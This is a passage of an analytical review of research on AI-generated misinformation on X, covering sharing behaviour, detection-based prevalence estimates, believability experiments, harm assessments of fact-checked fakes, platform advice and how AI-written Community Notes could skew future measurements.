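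People also share things they don't believe. *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 988 Americans read 20 false statements about COVID-19, half of them written by GPT-4. The participants found the GPT-4 statements less accurate but were about equally willing to share both kinds. Perceived accuracy and willingness to share were only weakly correlated (0.162). The experiment used short texts and measured willingness to share, not actual sharing, so it can't explain why an AI-generated picture would spread further.

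Amusement fits the data on X better. The AI-generated posts had lighter themes and a lighter tone, and their largest advantage was in likes. A user can like a picture of an ice dragon sculpture without caring whether the sculpture is real. A gap remains after the regression controls for theme and sentiment, but these categories are too broad to separate more amusing posts from less amusing ones. For example, a spectacular picture and a false rumour about a film's budget both count as entertainment.

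Novelty may also help AI-generated posts spread, since image generators can show things that nobody has seen before. The evidence that novelty makes people share is mixed. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports a link between novelty and sharing on Twitter. In two controlled experiments, however, changing how novel the information was had no effect on sharing, and people preferred to share what fitted their existing beliefs. That preference might favour AI-generated posts, because anyone can generate a picture that fits their followers' beliefs.

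An earlier study by the same Giessen researchers, Drolsbach and Pröllochs, suggests that persuasiveness may affect spread after all. Among misleading tweets from the early years of Community Notes, those that contributors had called believable received 217% more retweets than the rest, after adjusting for sentiment and account characteristics. The researchers suggested that people use social media for enjoyment and enjoy sharing something less if they don't believe it.

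The two results conflict, but contributors rated believability in the earlier study and Gemma rated it in the later one. Contributors called nearly all the tweets believable, which left only about 800 for comparison. They could also see how popular a tweet was, and may have called it believable partly because so many people had shared it. Gemma received only the text and media of each post, though its ratings may not match what users thought either.

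The results for harmfulness also conflict. In the earlier study, tweets that contributors had called harmful received 41% fewer retweets, and Drolsbach and Pröllochs concluded that the most viral misinformation is often not the most worrying. In the revised version of the later study, the few posts that Gemma rated highly harmful received about 49% more reposts than those it rated low, but 12% fewer likes.

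## What evidence from outside Community Notes says about exposure, belief and harm

The Giessen study covered only posts with a Helpful note, and a language model judged how believable and harmful each post was. Other researchers have looked for AI-generated content among ordinary posts, asked people whether they believe AI-written news, and assessed what damage particular fakes could do.

### How much AI-generated content people posted

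*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. The posts were collected through keyword searches, so they include true, false and silly ones. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each of about 2.5 million images was AI-generated. For text, they trained a smaller model on tweets from the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed, and on imitations of those tweets by four AI models. The detectors classified 12.33% of the images and 1.37% of the texts as AI-generated.

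Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.96 in tests (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But half of the test items were AI-generated, and false alarms matter more when AI-generated items are rare. If GPT-4o missed 4% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, the true share of AI-generated images was about 9%. The error rate on X may well be higher, since the test images came from a general web collection and galleries of AI art, not from election memes. The text figure of 1.37% is even less certain, because a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for most of it.

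The paper also attributes 80% of the AI-generated images to roughly 10% of "image spreaders". The 10% must be a share of everyone who posted images of any kind, not just of the 88,045 users who posted at least one AI-generated image. If 8,800 of those users had posted 80% of the roughly 275,000 AI-generated images, the other 79,000 would have posted an average of less than one each. Ten percent of all image posters is about 38,000 users, or 43% of those who posted AI-generated images, so these images came from a fairly broad group.

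It is tempting to set the 12.33% beside the Giessen study's 7.3%, but the first is a share of all election images and the second a share of misleading posts with a Helpful note. An obvious AI cartoon of a candidate riding a lion counts towards the first figure and probably not the second, because it misleads nobody. The two kinds of share are related as follows:

AI odds among flagged posts = AI odds among all posts × (flagging rate for AI posts / flagging rate for other posts)

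The odds are the AI-generated share divided by the remaining share, so 12.33% corresponds to odds of 0.141. In the Giessen study, 6.1% of the political posts were AI-generated, which would make AI-generated posts about half as likely to be flagged as others. Chrysidis and his colleagues found that 16.3% of images with notes were AI-generated, which would make AI-generated posts 1.4 times as likely to be flagged. The results conflict because the samples differ in subject, period and type of post, and the 6.1% includes posts without pictures. A valid comparison would need both shares from the same set of posts.

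None of these shares measures exposure directly. If few people saw the AI-generated election images, those images could have made up 12% of the images posted but a much smaller part of what users saw.

### Whether people believe AI-written news more

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 members of online panels in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. They chose eight real and eight fake news items about the Russia-Ukraine war, each with a photograph. They then used GPT-4o to produce a new version of each item from its headline, with a similar headline, a short text and a generated image.

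Each participant saw eight items: two real and two fake from human sources, and two real and two fake from GPT-4o. Nobody saw both versions of the same story or knew which items were AI-generated. Participants used four-point scales to rate how real each item seemed and how likely they were to share it.

On average, participants rated their belief in fake news at 2.15 and in real news at 2.60. Belief differed much less between AI-generated items (2.40) and human-written ones (2.34). In a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics, belief was 0.50 standard deviations lower for human-written fakes than for real news and 0.43 lower for AI-generated fakes, so people found the AI-generated fakes very slightly more believable. Willingness to share hardly differed (1.86 for AI-generated items and 1.84 for human-written ones). The results were similar in all 27 countries, including those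 that border Russia or Ukraine.

The standard errors were only 0.01 because there were so many participants. But the model accounted for differences between people and countries, not between stories. Because there were few stories, a couple of unusually plausible headlines could have produced the whole gap of 0.07. Stefkovics and Gere warn that the findings may reflect the particular headlines or AI outputs they used.

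The study also tested a narrow use of AI. GPT-4o elaborated on false claims that people had already invented, and local experts translated the English items, so most participants read a human translation of the AI's text. The result is decent evidence that an AI rewrite of a false story is about as believable as the original, but it doesn't show whether AI can invent more believable stories or tailor them to each reader.

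The experiment also doesn't settle much about pictures and video. Its images only illustrated a written claim, whereas on X the picture is often the claim itself, such as a photograph of an arrest that never happened. Text-only experiments, such as the one by Bashardoust and colleagues, provide even less evidence about this. A cloned voice may convince someone who would doubt the same words in print, or an odd pause may reveal that it is fake. The Giessen finding that AI-generated posts were less believable is compatible with this experiment, because those posts were probably mostly pictures and videos, and Gemma 3 had been told that they were misleading.

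### Which fakes could do harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of harm than Gemma's instructions did. They reviewed 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, and counted only real injuries to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief or a moment of anger was not enough. Their model asks four questions in order:

1. Is the claim substantially false, or is only a detail wrong?
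2. Would acting on it have serious consequences?
3. Do enough people believe it to cause those consequences?
4. Do the believers have the means and the motivation to act?

An item had substantive potential for harm if it passed every step and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar harm. Of the 112 items, 46 met this standard and 66 had little or no potential:

| Why the potential was limited | Items | Example |
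|---|---|---|
| Only a detail was wrong | 17 | An AI-generated image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, where he really was |
| Acting on it would not matter | 19 | A sports car left intact by the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters called fake |
| Believers could not or would not act | 6 | The Burj Khalifa on fire, which people in Dubai could see was false |

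The 46 included an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, a deepfake of a health expert selling menopause supplements, and a fake article that used the financial adviser Martin Lewis to promote a trading platform. Politics was the most common theme, often in the form of fake announcements by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, of new fines or charges.

The third question may explain much of the difference from Gemma's ratings, in which about 62% of the AI-generated posts were medium or high in harmfulness. Those ratings had to be based on what could happen if people believed a post. If Cunliffe-Jones and his colleagues had also assumed belief, the 24 items that too few people believed would have gone on to the fourth question, and at most 70 items (62.5%) would have passed, instead of 41%. However, they judged belief partly from the replies to each post, and people who reply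 may not be typical of those who see it.

A large audience was a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm, similar to the 59% for the whole collection. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions. Some harms require only one person in the right position to act, though others, such as a changed election result, require thousands.

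The 41% is probably too high for AI-generated misinformation in general, because Full Fact favours claims that could damage people's lives. The figure also refers to potential harm. For example, the researchers concluded that a fake image of a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting could have provoked enough abuse to affect his health, but they found no evidence that it had.

It is also unclear how much of this harm to attribute to AI. The fact checks described AI involvement as certain in only 33 of the 112 cases and as "almost certain" in another 13. In the rest, they described it as likely or possible, or did not assess it. A skilled impersonator could have voiced some of the Starmer announcements. The study also cannot show whether AI-generated misinformation is more harmful than conventional misinformation, because it has no matching set of conventional items.

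### How the advice to platforms holds up

Drolsbach and Pröllochs advise platforms to look beyond large accounts, to use community fact-checking alongside other measures and to teach media literacy.

The election data partly support the advice on accounts. Chen and colleagues ranked users by how many AI-generated posts they had published and how often others had reposted them. The top 1% for images were 128 accounts, of which 82.8% paid for X Premium and half were clearly right-leaning. Watching only these accounts would miss most of the roughly 38,000 users who posted 80% of the AI-generated images. But large accounts can give a fake a huge audience, whoever made it. Elon Musk shared the Birmingham hospital image, which reached more than 1.7 million views, and a retired US general's post of an AI-altered image of a shooting in Minneapolis received more than 9 million. Platforms need to watch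 smaller accounts to find fakes early and large ones to limit how many people see them.

Recent elections show why community fact-checking needs to be combined with other measures. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that 93.1% of the posts it had sampled with false claims about the US midterms carried no Community Note. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. The newspaper quotes NewsGuard as saying that 93.1% of the "claims" went unflagged, but no whole number of the 27 claims equals 93.1%. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) gives the figure as a share of posts, and adds that the posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims went unflagged.

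NewsGuard's figure covers all false election claims, so it isn't a failure rate for AI-generated posts. Raters agree more easily on notes about AI-generated videos than on notes about falsely captioned ones, so the failure rate for obvious fakes may be lower. The news reports also don't explain how NewsGuard chose the posts or how long it gave contributors to respond, and both matter for interpreting the figure.

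An older study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, suggests that the main obstacle to displaying notes is getting raters to agree. It examined 283 misleading election posts with at least one proposed note (The Spokesman-Review, 2024). Contributors had proposed accurate notes on 229 of them, but X displayed notes on only 20. Writing notes faster doesn't remove this obstacle. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) recalls a false claim that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes passed the rating process.

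Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues want the British government to require watermarks on AI-generated content. This would help only partly. Watermarks were present in 36 of the 112 items, and fact-checkers needed Google's detection tool, SynthID, to find them in 13 of those. Labels visible to everyone may not change beliefs much either, since Stefkovics and Gere describe the research on labelling as mixed.

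The experiment supports teaching people to check claims more than teaching them to spot AI. No group was much good at telling AI-generated items from human-made ones. Participants with more education, and those who did better on a test of reflective thinking, were better at telling real news from fake, but these differences between people don't prove that a course would produce the same skill.

Lessons that only make people more suspicious could do harm. Participants rated 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones as mostly or completely real. If nine out of ten news items a person reads are true, then at these rates, of every 100 items, they would doubt about 39 true ones and believe only about three false ones. A good course would have to increase trust in accurate news as well as doubt about fakes.

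### How AI-written notes could change later measurements

X began letting developers submit AI-written notes in 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 of them from 24 accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They made up 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those that X displayed. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta reported that by October, six AI writers run by X dominated the system.

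The Giessen sample ends in January 2025, so AI-written notes did not affect it. They would affect a repeat of the study, because the method finds AI-generated posts through the notes. R Street Institute found that AI writers ticked the box for manipulated media on 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers. If AI writers produced half of the Helpful notes, and their notes identified AI-generated content three times as often as human ones, a measured share of 7.3% would rise to about 14.6% even if users posted the same things as before. The real effect could be smaller, since AI writers tick most boxes more often and the manipulated media box also covers hand-edited pictures.

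The themes would probably shift too. X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics and 5.7% of human-written ones, so the AI rate was nearly three times the human rate. For celebrities and entertainment it was only about twice as high (22.2% against 11.2%). A later sample could therefore contain more political posts, and readers could easily mistake this for a change in what people post.

Measurements of spread could also change. DiResta's AI writer looks for posts where users have requested a note, and these tend to have very large audiences. It also has trouble reading official websites, many of which block automated visitors, so it often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker has covered a rumour. If other AI writers work the same way, future samples will be skewed towards posts that are already popular or in the news.

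Errors could also become harder to notice. The Giessen method depends on note writers who trace pictures to their source. If an AI writer instead relies on the image alone and calls a real photograph fake, and raters accept the note, Gemma will repeat the mistake. A new model or prompt in one of the busiest AI writers could also change a large share of the notes overnight, whereas thousands of human contributors are unlikely to start making the same mistake on the same day.

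Researchers can check for much of this by repeating the analysis with only human-written notes and seeing whether a trend remains, because X's public data show which accounts write notes automatically. The check works as long as people keep choosing posts as they did before. The number of human notes stayed fairly stable up to March 2026, but contributors may increasingly skip posts that already have an AI-written note, which would change the set of posts that human notes cover.
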